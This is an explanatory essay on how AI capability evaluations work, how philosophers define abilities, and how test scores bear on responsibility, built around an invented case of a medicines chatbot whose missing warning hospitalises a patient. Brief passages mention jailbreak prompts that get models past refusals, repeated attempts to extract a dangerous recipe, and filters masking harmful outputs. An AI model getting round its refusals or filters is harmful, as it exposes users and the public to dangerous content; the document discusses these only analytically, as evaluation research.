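# Capability evaluations and responsibility for harm done by deployed AI systems

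## What capability tests measure and what responsibility means

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers run these tests before and after they release a model, and governments and outside firms also run them. The result is usually a score, such as the share of exam questions the model gets right or the share of software faults it repairs. Evaluators often choose test conditions to bring out the model's best performance.

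When a system built on the model hurts someone, people may also use the scores to argue about who is responsible. The injured person's lawyer may argue that the system could have given the right answer, because the model gave it in testing. The developer may cite the same score as proof that the model was sound when it was released. Whether the score supports either argument depends on what the test measured and what the speaker means by "responsible", and both vary more than everyday talk suggests.

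### An invented case

The following case, including its numbers, is invented. A *developer* trains a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. A small software firm, the *integrator*, builds a chatbot around the model to answer questions about medicines. The firm writes the standing instructions, the chat window and a filter on the replies. This surrounding software is called a scaffold. A clinic, the *deployer*, offers the chatbot to its patients. The patients who type questions are the *users*.

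Every prompt in the developer's tests included the patient's full history, and the model flagged 96% of dangerous drug combinations. The clinic's patients type a line or two on their phones, and the chatbot flags about 55% of the dangerous combinations in those conversations. One patient asks whether an over-the-counter painkiller is all right for a sore back but does not mention the blood thinner they have taken for years. The chatbot's reply contains no question about other drugs and no warning. The patient takes both drugs and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

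### How an evaluation works

An evaluator first turns a skill into something countable. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with Kevin, who supposedly can tell Ming vases from forgeries. An evaluator could give Kevin some vases and compare his verdicts with the known facts, or ask him which features reveal a forgery. A test that used only Yuan dynasty vases would show little about his skill with Ming vases unless the two were sufficiently alike. For the medicines model, someone has to decide whether a warning must name both drugs or whether "check with your pharmacist" is enough.

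The queries come next. Each query is a particular occasion on which the model can succeed or fail, with a condition for success. A query for Kevin is a single vase. A query for the medicines model might be a particular patient and pair of drugs, with an answer that pharmacists have settled beforehand. Harding and Sharadin call the procedure that turns a query into an input a "prompting strategy", and the same query can produce many different inputs. For example, the same patient and drugs can be presented in a page of medical history or in eight words about a sore back.

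The evaluator then fixes the background conditions, meaning everything around the model during the test. For Kevin these include the lighting and whether he may pick up the vase. For a language model they include the prompt, the settings that control how randomly it picks words, any tools it can call, and the filters on its input and output. Harding and Sharadin count all of this as background and reserve the word "model" for the mathematical function at the core, though they concede that the boundary is largely a convention. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates the identity of the tested system from its "operational context". On either account, the developer's 96% applies to the model under a particular set of conditions, which the integrator and the clinic changed.

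How helpful the test conditions should be depends on the purpose of the test. Bringing out a model's performance through better prompts, added tools, further training or repeated attempts is called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the official guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, reasonably gives different advice for different purposes. It recommends that evaluators look for prompts that suit the model when they want to know what it is capable of, because a prompt that works badly shows little about what a better one would have produced. To find out how useful the model will be to customers, evaluators should instead imitate how customers use it, including their prompt format and style of interaction. The developer in the invented case tested what the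 model was capable of, which was fine as long as nobody took the result as a measure of its usefulness to customers.

The last step is scoring, where Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the criterion, here an adequate warning, with the metric, here the percentage flagged. The percentage also has to be based on many queries. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every word at random. It would eventually produce any given correct answer, but nobody would credit it with the skill. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the cause may be an unstable output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer. The paper defines capability as a stable pattern across items that share similar conditions. By this standard, the one missed warning is very weak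 evidence about the chatbot. The 55% is stronger evidence because it describes a pattern across short messages from patients, which count as a set of similar conditions.

Evaluators do not yet agree on many of the details. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, US standards institute NIST's 2026 call for comments on its draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

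### Capability and propensity

A model may be able to do something but seldom do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It produces poor allocations because of the bias, not because it lacks skill.

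They also give the distinction a mathematical form. For capabilities they use a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the capability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the item, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. When θ equals b, the chance is one half. With a equal to 1, a test-taker two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time. More capability never lowers the chance of success, but too much of a propensity can do as much damage as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit. They rescale the product so that success is certain in the middle of the band and has a chance of roughly one half at either edge. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for sure, a 50% chance of $30, and a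 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10.

The experiments covered four propensities in six families of language models. The researchers shifted the models' tendencies in either direction and used questions easy enough that lack of skill would not explain the failures. Their estimates from one set of questions predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. One of the four propensities was ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one does not know about. That habit could explain what went wrong in the clinic. A chatbot may have all the pharmacological information it needs and still answer a question about painkillers immediately, when it should first ask what else the patient takes.

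It would be convenient to label the 96% a capability and the 55% a propensity, but both are frequencies. The difference lies in how the conditions came about. The developer picked conditions that would help, so the 96% serves as evidence of what the model can do. The 55% records what the chatbot does in the clinic, whatever mixture of missing information, bad habit and missing skill lies behind it. Even the first figure means little without its conditions attached. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". (Philosophers have a related pair of terms, generic ability and specific ability, for what a thing can do in general and what it can do in the circumstances it is actually in. "Situated ability" is a plainer label for specific ability.)

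Regulators also draw this distinction. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the European Union's code for developers of general-purpose models divides the sources of large-scale risk into capabilities, such as skill at cyberattack, and propensities, such as unreliable performance. A developer who follows the code therefore cannot rely on a high capability score alone when assessing risk.

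### Abilities to harm and abilities to avoid harm

People who argue over an accident use "capability" in two opposite senses. A *harm capability* is the ability to produce a harmful output, such as a working recipe for a poison. An *avoidance capability* is the ability to produce a safe or correct output at the point where a harmful one appeared. Favourable prompting has different implications for each.

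Harding and Sharadin remark that for something like hate speech, we may be concerned if a model produces it in any situation at all. An evaluator who searches for the worst prompt makes a test for harm more realistic, because a malicious user would do the same. Low reliability offers limited comfort. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous recipe on each independent attempt, a person who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting it. A low score from an evaluator who barely tried is worse than useless, because it reassures people without reason.

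When a test measures whether a model avoids harm, the same effort at prompting makes the test less like actual use. The patient needs the warning in reply to the message they wrote, and patients in a waiting room don't search for the wording that makes a chatbot safest. A model that warns once in a hundred times does not protect them, even if an expert could get it to warn more often. The 96% shows that the model could give the warning when somebody supplied the history, but it doesn't predict how often the model will warn patients in the clinic. The 55% doesn't show that the model lacks the pharmacological knowledge, because a model can fail to show what it knows when the prompt has little detail.

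In the clinic case, nearly all of the argument will be about avoidance, because the harmful output was an ordinary reply with a sentence missing, which any model that can write could produce. No attacker was trying to extract it.

### Four things called responsibility

"Responsible" needs the same treatment. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, a team of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers, separate four senses of the word, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and machines, relays similar senses as plain questions from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: what made this happen, who must answer for it, who is liable, and whose duty was it to do something? (The Declaration adds a fifth sense, about how trustworthy a person or organisation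 is, which Porter and colleagues leave out of their four.)

The first sense of responsibility is causation alone. Porter and colleagues define a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By this definition, the chatbot's silence was a cause, but so were the patient's short message, the integrator's decision not to connect the chatbot to medical records, and the prescription for the blood thinner. This sense cannot settle much by itself, because it includes even the doctor, whose prescription was sound.

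Blameworthiness requires more than causing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two cases that show the difference. Young children cause damage but lack the powers that make blame appropriate. An adult who causes an explosion by flipping a switch may not deserve blame if they had no reason to expect it. Test results matter a good deal to the second excuse, because a developer or clinic that has seen a worrying score can less credibly say it had no reason to expect harm.

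Legal liability means being subject to a court's sanction, which may be compensation, an order or a punishment. Sources differ on how closely liability follows causation. Porter and colleagues call causal responsibility a necessary condition of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on the same taxonomy, says a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. The second statement fits the law better, at least if "contributed" refers to the employer's own conduct. A clinic could owe its patient money even if nobody at the clinic did anything blameworthy.

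The remaining sense of responsibility is duty, which attaches to a role before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues include under it the tasks that come with a job as well as moral and legal duties, among them the duty of care, which a person breaches by falling below the standard of a reasonable person doing the same work. A party can breach a duty to test even if no harm follows. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, compatible with the party's other duties, and achievable with the abilities and support that the party has. They think it unrealistic, for instance, to expect a human to take over a self-driving car instantaneously. Whether anyone had a duty to test the chatbot on one-line messages therefore depends partly on who was in a position to do it. The developer may never have heard of the clinic, while the integrator designed the box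 that patients type into and the clinic knows its patients.

### Four parties and a disputed fifth

Bengio and colleagues describe responsibility for AI harms as spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and they say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can cope. One company can fill several of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot to the public. In the invented case the roles are separate, and each party controlled something that the others did not. The developer controlled the training and the original tests, and the integrator controlled the scaffold. The clinic decided whether to offer the chatbot and what to tell its patients, and the patient controlled the message. Porter and colleagues refer to the resulting difficulty by its established name, the "problem of many hands". So many people influence the outcome that it is hard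 to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them.

Some would also hold the AI system itself responsible. Porter and colleagues accept that it can be a cause and can have tasks, but they deny that it can be blameworthy, liable or under a duty. Legal systems do not recognise AI systems as persons, and Porter and colleagues argue that they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose not to act as they do. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that AI systems lack consciousness, sentience or understanding. This is the majority position, though it has critics. Hart used the term "capacity-responsibility" for the psychological abilities a person needs in order to be answerable, such as understanding, reasoning and self-control. Capability test scores do not settle the dispute, because a score for spotting drug interactions, for example, measures something much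 narrower than these abilities.

The patient's lawyer will want both figures, the 96% to show that the model could have given a warning and the 55% to show that its failure to do so was not due to chance. The developer will emphasize the 96%, which describes the model before anyone else worked on it. The integrator and the clinic will say that they relied on that figure, and the patient will say that nobody mentioned either one. Which figure bears on whose responsibility, and in which sense of the word?

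## Generic ability and ability in a situation

The phrase "could have" is just as ambiguous when applied to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two well-trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racket and a ball, and nothing prevents her from serving. The other has no racket or ball and is miles from a court. Both can serve in the sense that they have learned how and have done it many times. This is generic ability, which many philosophers call *general* ability. Only the player at the line can also serve in her present situation, which is situated, or *specific*, ability.

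Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, quotes a similar example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who says he is able to golf, although he has not played for years, and then adds: "I am not able to golf just now." He is in his office, which is too small to hold a golf course. If the second statement made the first false, we could not distinguish Mele from someone who had never learned the game. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, quotes Mele's definitions of the two kinds of ability. A general practical ability is the kind that people attribute to someone even though they know the person has no opportunity to use it at the time, and have no particular occasion in mind. A specific practical ability is an ability, at a given time, to do something either then or on a specified later occasion.

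The jurist Tony Honoré had made much the same distinction in 1964, between two uses of the word "can". Jaster reports his example of the general use, a typist who says she can type sixty words a minute. She means that she normally succeeds when she tries, so one lucky minute would not make her claim true. For a particular action, Honoré thought that someone who tried to do it could do it if, and only if, they succeeded.

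Sometimes "can" means only that someone has an opportunity. Kittle points out that a British citizen can apply for a British passport whether or not they are capable of filling in the form. J.L. Austin, whose 1956 lecture on "can" started much of this discussion, used "all-in" for the sense that requires both ability and opportunity. A person can lose a situated ability because of something outside them, such as a missing racket, or because of something in them. Clarke, in *I Didn't Think of That*, gives the example of the guitarist Richard Thompson, fast asleep with a guitar beside him. Thompson still has his generic ability to play, but he can't play at that moment because he is asleep.

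### Neighbouring distinctions

Kadri Vihvelin draws a similar-sounding distinction between *narrow* abilities, which a person has because of their internal constitution alone, and *wide* abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Two exact physical duplicates would have the same narrow abilities, even if one of them was locked in a cupboard. Narrow abilities are not the same as generic ones. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) observe that a drunk gymnast loses the narrow ability to do a handstand but keeps the generic one. Jaster also mentions the ability to baptise, which someone can keep for decades but which depends on the practices of a church as well as on the person.

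An ability can also be general because it works in many different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such an ability *global*, and *local* if it works only in a narrow range. The distinction is Kittle's, and he illustrates it with people who memorise packs of cards. Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack only while he listens to one particular song. Margot can do it to any music whatsoever. Neither can do it in silence, so in a silent room neither has the situated ability. Their generic abilities still differ, because Margot's would work in far more places than Marvin's. (Kittle's own words for the pair are "generic" and "specific", which invites confusion. Marvin's very restricted ability is still generic in the sense that applies to the tennis players, because he keeps it when the music stops.)

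A local ability can be worth having. Kittle imagines Dan, a nervous learner who can drive only on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic. If a friend needs boxes moved down such a road on a fine, quiet Sunday, Dan can truthfully offer to help, but Mieko, who has never sat in a car, cannot.

Mele also distinguishes *simple* from *intentional* ability. People have the simple ability to do whatever they in fact do, so anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in this sense. An intentional ability requires some control over the result, though philosophers disagree about how much. *Agents' abilities*, Mele's 2003 article, adds a more reliable kind of ability, which he associates with promising. No one should promise to roll a six with a fair die, because no one can do it reliably. A single success therefore proves very little. The philosopher Anthony Kenny made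 this point with the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not do it again.

### Would she do it if she tried?

These distinctions sort abilities into kinds but do not say what an ability is. One old answer, which goes back to David Hume and which G.E. Moore made famous in 1912, ties ability to the will. Philosophers call it the conditional analysis, and its usual form is this:

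S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

To apply the analysis, we imagine a situation as much like the actual one as possible, except that S tries to A, and ask whether S succeeds. The tennis player at the service line passes this test and the player without a racket fails it, so the analysis looks like an account of situated ability. It agrees with ordinary judgement in a great many cases, and anyone who rejects it has to explain that agreement.

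Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample shows that a person can pass the test and still lack the ability. Someone offers a man a bowl of sweets, some of them small, round and red. He has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he had chosen a red sweet he would have taken it, since his hand works and the bowl is within reach. Yet he is "utterly unable to touch one". The test goes wrong because he would choose a red sweet only if the aversion had lifted, so imagining that he chooses one removes what disables him. Vetter and Jaster discuss a parallel case, a woman in a coma. She would raise her arm if she tried, but only because she would have to be out of the coma to try.

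Donald Davidson proposed replacing trying with desires and beliefs, which are not themselves actions. On his version, a person can do something if they would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, convincingly, that this version still fails for the man with the sweets, who cannot form the desire for a red one.

The other half of the analysis has trouble with a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would make the putt if she tried. The analysis therefore implies that she lacked the ability to make it, which is a strange conclusion.

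A defender can reply that the analysis covers only situated ability, which the golfer lacked, and that she still has the generic ability to sink putts of this kind. This reply is coherent and agrees with Honoré's view of the particular "can", but it means that every failed attempt proves a lack of situated ability. Vetter and Jaster give the example of someone who tries to pick up a coin and lets it slip. Most people would say that this person was able to pick it up but fumbled. The reply also fails to answer the case of the red sweets, because Lehrer's man has neither the generic nor the situated ability to take one.

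### Masked abilities

Philosophers who study dispositions, such as fragility and solubility, ran into a similar problem with the obvious definition of a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging is still fragile, but it would not break if struck. In the standard terminology, the packaging *masks* the fragility, which means that the glass keeps the disposition while something else stops it from showing.

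Abilities seem to behave in the same way. A gymnast doesn't lose the ability to do a handstand by stepping onto a rocking boat, although she would fall over if she tried one there. A gust of wind that pushes the golfer's ball off line masks her ability to putt. Michael Fara took the parallel seriously and in 2008 proposed to explain abilities as dispositions:

An agent has the ability to perform an action in given circumstances if and only if it is disposed to perform that action when it tries to in those circumstances.

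This adds one word to the conditional analysis. Because a disposition can be present but masked, a missed putt no longer proves that the golfer lacked the ability.

The case of the red sweets is harder for Fara to explain. According to Vetter and Jaster, he answers that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions it cannot be in. A rubber ball nailed to a wall cannot drop, so it has no disposition to bounce when dropped. Likewise, a person who cannot try to take a red sweet has no disposition to take one when trying. Randolph Clarke, who used the example of the sleeping guitarist, replied that this makes a ball's bounciness depend on whether it is nailed down, and salt's solubility on whether it is sealed in an unbreakable container. Clarke seems right, because a ball's bounciness depends on what it is made of, which the nail does not change.

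Clarke has a further objection, which concerns masking itself. Suppose something would stop me if I tried to act, and I have no say in whether it is there or whether it would stop me. Clarke argues that I may keep the capacity, but then "it is not up to me whether I exercise that capacity". Kittle (2015), in *Free will and the ability to do otherwise*, gives an example that fits this description. Olivia is sitting in her office, and somebody has quietly locked the door from the outside. She is awake and can walk and turn door handles, so she is able to leave in a sense that a severely paralysed person is not. But whether she leaves is not up to her, and people often want to know what was up to a person before they blame anyone.

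Fara's defenders can answer that Olivia has kept her generic ability and that their account was only about generic ability. That answer saves the account but leaves her situated ability unexplained. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) offers a principle that accommodates both sides. An obstacle on one occasion can mask an ability that consists in success across a suitable range of circumstances, but it can't mask an ability whose description includes every detail of the situation, because the obstacle is then part of the description. The locked door therefore masks Olivia's ability to leave rooms, whereas she lacks the ability to leave this room with this door locked.

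### The share of successes

Jaster builds the idea of a range directly into the definition. On this "success view", in a simplified form, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they do it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. The proportion is a fraction, which Jaster calls the modal success rate:

modal success rate = (relevant situations in which S intends to A and does A) / (relevant situations in which S intends to A)

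The fraction covers possible situations, most of which never happen, so a track record is only evidence of the rate. Someone who has never had a reason to light a match may still be able to light one.

This definition gives the right result in both cases that defeated the conditional analysis. The golfer missed one putt, but most of his possible putts go in, so he has the ability. For the man with the sweets, the relevant situations are those in which he has his aversion, and he does not intend to take a red one in any of them. Jaster requires some situations in which the person intends to act, so the man lacks the ability.

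The result depends almost entirely on which situations count as "relevant", so the same formula can give opposite results for the same person at the same moment. Jaster's example is Fred, a practised gymnast with a broken arm. Assessing his generic ability to do a handstand means holding fixed his muscles and sense of balance while letting the state of his arm vary. He succeeds in most of the resulting situations, so he has the generic ability. Assessing his situated ability means holding the broken arm fixed as well. He then fails nearly every time, so he lacks the situated ability.

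Situated ability comes in grades, depending on how much of the situation we hold fixed. If we fix every detail, only the actual situation is left, and the success rate must be one or zero. By that standard, a person who clears a fence by luck was able to clear it, and a swimmer who stayed dry because she didn't want to get her hair wet was unable to swim. Jaster thinks that people who say "she could have swum" usually hold her surroundings and physical condition fixed but let her motives vary, which makes the statement true.

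Suppose there are 100 relevant situations. Whittle describes Sally, a singer who freezes whenever her aunt is present. If the aunt is present in five of the situations and Sally sings in the other 95, her success rate is 95% overall and zero in front of her aunt. Whittle also imagines someone who can clear a five-foot bar only in one fortunate set of circumstances. If those circumstances make up five of the 100 situations, the jumper's success rate is 5% overall and 100% in those five. A high success rate across a wide range of situations therefore doesn't determine the rate in a particular part of that range, and a perfect rate in one part is weak evidence of the rate across the whole. Kittle notes that a person who succeeds across a wide range must succeed in some narrower range, but not necessarily the one in question.

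Ability under some conditions is sometimes evidence of ability under others. If Dina can drive on narrow, icy roads in high winds, she can presumably drive on ordinary roads, because each of those conditions makes driving harder. The same inference doesn't work for Dan, because all of his conditions make driving easier.

One of Kittle's referees objected that so much freedom in choosing situations would give a mediocre tennis player the ability to beat a grand slam champion, provided that the champion was anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts this. The mediocre player does have the ability to beat a champion in that state, which somebody who has never held a racket lacks. This is different from the ability to beat a grand slam champion, and the two look the same only when someone leaves out the conditions.

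The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about accounts of this type, that a person's abilities should not depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them. Abilities need not depend on those interests, because Fred's success rates with a broken arm and with a sound one are both facts about Fred, and the speaker's interests only determine which rate "able" refers to.

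Two technical problems remain. First, no single threshold counts as "high enough". People expect near-perfect success before they say someone can walk, but much less before they say someone can score penalties. Second, there seem to be infinitely many possible situations, and it is not obvious what a proportion of an infinite set means. Kittle, whose account also relies on a "suitable proportion", admits that it needs a solution to this problem.

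### Which ability comes first

Philosophers also disagree about which kind of ability explains the other. On the more familiar view, a situated ability is a generic ability plus an opportunity. In Kittle's more precise version, every generic ability comes with a description of the circumstances in which success counts, such as narrow, icy roads, and an opportunity is any actual set of circumstances that fits the description. Dina therefore has the situated ability to drive on narrow, icy roads when she has the generic one and is on such a road.

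Some people, however, seem to have a situated ability without the matching generic ability. Jaster imagines a child who cannot work most lighters but is holding a firecracker and a lighter that is extremely easy to use. She can light the firecracker in that situation, although she has no general ability to light firecrackers. Kittle could reply that the child does have a very local generic ability to light firecrackers with lighters like this one. This reply works, but if generic abilities can be described that narrowly, any repeatable success will count as a generic ability plus an opportunity, and the generic ability will explain very little.

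John Maier's *The Agentive Modalities* (2013) reverses the order, starting from the notion of an option, roughly an act open to a person at a given time, which it does not try to define in other terms. To have a generic ability is to have the right pattern of options across a range of circumstances. The child with the lighter is no puzzle on this view, because she has one option but not the wider pattern. Jaster partly agrees, since nobody could have the generic ability to light a match if there were no possible situation in which they meant to light one and did. It therefore makes sense to think of a generic ability as made up of situated ones, provided most of them can remain merely possible.

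The weak point in Maier's view is that it leaves the notion of an option undefined. If an untrained person stood at the service line next to the tennis player, with the same racket and ball, serving would be an option only for the player. The obvious explanation is that she has trained for years, which seems to appeal to her generic ability. This is a good reason to start from generic ability, as philosophers who analyse abilities as dispositions do.

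The choice matters less on Jaster's formula, which covers both kinds of ability and changes only which facts are held fixed. The dispute is also partly verbal. "Situated ability" can be defined to include the matching generic ability or to leave it out, and Jaster regards both uses as legitimate. On either view, an argument from one kind of ability to the other needs an extra premise. Inferring what a person could have done on the day from what they can generally do requires showing that they had the opportunity, which the player without a racket lacked. Inferring a general ability from one success requires showing that the success would have carried over to other circumstances, and the child's success with the easy lighter would not have.

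## When an AI model counts as having a capability

Harding and Sharadin apply this philosophy to language models. They ask what makes a claim about a model's generic abilities true, such as "this model can add two-digit numbers". Their account doesn't require a model to be an agent, just as people can say that warm air can hold more moisture than cold air without supposing that the air has intentions.

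### The practitioners' view

The crudest test of a model is to give it one query under one set of background conditions and see whether it succeeds. Kevin, the vase expert, could pass such a test half the time by tossing a coin. Harding and Sharadin therefore require reliability. The more reliably a model does something, the stronger the evidence that it can do it. Their extreme case is UNIFORM, a model that picks every word at random.

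They also demand that an account separate competence from performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is behaviour on a particular occasion. If dim light stops Kevin from recognising a forgery, he still has the competence to do it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. A language model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions may likewise fail to answer in the required format, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the other options. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that limits on computation can also hide a competence.

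Showing a language model a few worked examples, or asking it to reason step by step, raises its scores on many tasks, and an adversarial prompt (a "jailbreak") can get it to answer requests that it normally refuses. On one set of abstract puzzles, scores rose significantly when researchers changed only how the software split the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Harding and Sharadin think that in all these cases the capability stays the same and only the means of bringing it out changes.

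It is easy to write a definition that meets both demands, and they believe that most practitioners already work with one:

A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X.

The word "reliably" rules out UNIFORM, and "some" allows for failures under bad conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, still takes this view. It counts a problem as within a model's capability when the probability of success reaches a fixed threshold, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses.

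### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A threshold excludes luck, but Kevin could also sort every vase correctly because he has seen them all before, with their labels. Or he might separate the battered vases from the pristine ones on a day when the forgeries happened to be the battered ones. In both cases he meets the practitioners' definition but may be unable to detect a forgery. Harding and Sharadin's remaining requirement is that an account give no credit for such coincidences.

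In their example for language models, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's reply of 57 is correct, but nobody would take it as evidence that the model can add. The same is true if he tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60 and it happens to produce 57.

Real evaluations have had this problem. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on shortcuts. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes one of them, which was to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence built from its words. By that rule, "the dog bit the man" implies "the man bit the dog". BERT scored lower on examples that the researchers wrote to make the shortcuts give wrong answers. Other researchers testing GPT-4's causal reasoning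 found that the model had largely memorised one of the standard datasets.

It sounds odd to say that a model did something it could not do. Harding and Sharadin accept that in one sense of "can", much like Alfred Mele's simple ability, a model can do whatever it does. But that sense is no use for evaluating models, because UNIFORM can do nearly anything in it. They also do not rule out shortcuts. If Kevin's rule of thumb, sorting by wear, gave the right answer for every possible vase, they would say that he can detect forgeries by using it, but there is some possible vase for which it would give the wrong answer.

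### The conditional analysis of model abilities

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a version of the old conditional analysis, on which a person can do something if they would do it if they tried:

A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across the queries for X: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, the model succeeds in doing X.

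"Trying" is shorthand for the "if" clause. An output can be directed at X and still be wrong, so a model can try and fail, as the golfer did with her putt.

They propose a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at X. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to X, and stay the same when the input changes in a way that doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and remain 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model told to output 57 fails the test because it gives the same answer when the numbers change. The model told to pick a random number fails because its answer is liable to change when only the wording does. An evaluator can also check directly whether a model is following an instruction to output 57, by replacing the 57 in the user's instruction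 with another number and seeing whether the output follows.

Taken literally, the test makes mistakes in both directions. A model that multiplies 23 and 34 instead of adding them answers 782. That answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording, so it counts as an attempt to add. A perfect adder can fail the test because it answers 57 for both 23 + 34 and 24 + 33, even though the numbers have changed. Harding and Sharadin's more general advice avoids both mistakes. They suggest looking for changes that would affect the output differently under each rival explanation. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 leaves the sum at 57 but changes the product to 792, which distinguishes the adder from the multiplier. To choose this change, the evaluator first has to think of multiplication as a possible explanation.

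Harding and Sharadin admit other limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the evaluator has few irrelevant changes to try. A test of behaviour also cannot distinguish two capabilities that would always produce the same behaviour, such as real understanding of a text and a flawless sense of which words go together. In such cases, they would examine the model's internal computations.

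### Running the evaluation

On this analysis, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can add first decides what counts as success and generates many pairs of numbers. She picks several sets of background conditions and runs every pair under each of them. She then discards every output where the model was not trying to add, using a test for trying that she chose in advance. Ordinary tests leave out this step. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set of conditions, it can add.

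Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can add, using 500 pairs of numbers and three prompts. When asked a plain question, the model attempts 450 of the pairs and gets 360 right, or 80% of its attempts. When asked to show its working, it again attempts 450 but gets 446 right, or 99%. The third prompt prints the answer above the question, and the model gets all 500 right. But when the evaluator changes the printed answer, the model's output changes to match, so she discards all 500 results. If she had kept them, the third prompt would have looked like the best. She still concludes that the model can add, because one good set of conditions is enough.

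Harding and Sharadin use this step to make comparisons between models fairer. Different models need different prompts to do well, so each should be tested under the conditions that suit it best, provided those conditions do not give it the answer. The step also distinguishes prompting with worked examples, which helps a model identify the task and so try more often, from prompting for step-by-step reasoning, which raises its chance of success when it tries.

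A finding that a model lacks a capability is much less reliable than a finding that it has one, because "some set of background conditions" includes prompts that nobody has thought of yet, and an evaluator can run only a few.

Discarding outputs can leave most of the clinic's patients who got no warning out of the chatbot's score. Suppose 100 conversations involve a dangerous combination of drugs and the chatbot gives a warning in 55 of them. The patient with the sore back never mentioned the blood thinner, so the message and the reply would have been the same if the patient had been taking a vitamin instead. By the behavioural test, the reply was therefore not an attempt to spot a dangerous combination, and the evaluator discards it. If the evaluator discards 40 of the 45 replies without a warning for this reason, the chatbot has succeeded in 55 of 60 attempts, or 92%. That may be a fair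 measure of whether the model can recognise dangerous combinations.

As a partial remedy, Harding and Sharadin recommend also reporting how often the model tries (60 times in 100 in this example) when people care about what it will do in practice. They add that a verdict deserves less trust when the model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, offers a way to keep every conversation in the count. It measures the probability of success on a task while the experimenter controls the results of the earlier tasks on which it depends:

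Cap(X; a) = P(success on X | the experimenter sets the prerequisites of X to a)

A model's "natural" capability is its performance when the experimenter supplies no prerequisites. Its "intrinsic" capability is its performance when given correct prerequisites, and its "resilience" capability is its performance when given false ones. The chatbot must find out what else the patient takes, a prerequisite for spotting the danger, so its natural capability is about 55%. Giving it each patient's list of medicines would measure its intrinsic capability, and the difference between the two would show how much of the failure came from the missing history.

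### Memorised answers and perfect filters

The analysis so far concerns generic ability. To adapt it to a particular deployment, Harding and Sharadin restrict the queries to those the model will receive there. They hold fixed everything the user cannot change, which for a commercial chatbot usually means everything except the prompt. When they test whether the model is trying, they consider only changes to the input that could occur in that setting.

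A model that has memorised its test data fails on new questions, so it lacks the generic ability. But it has the situated ability if it works somewhere that never produces an unfamiliar question. For example, a model that had memorised answers about common drug combinations would succeed in a clinic as long as patients' prescriptions involved only those combinations.

In the opposite case, a filter blocks every harmful output from a model (though real filters miss some), so the model and filter together cannot produce one. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its generic ability to produce harmful outputs, but the filter masks that ability, so the model lacks the situated one.

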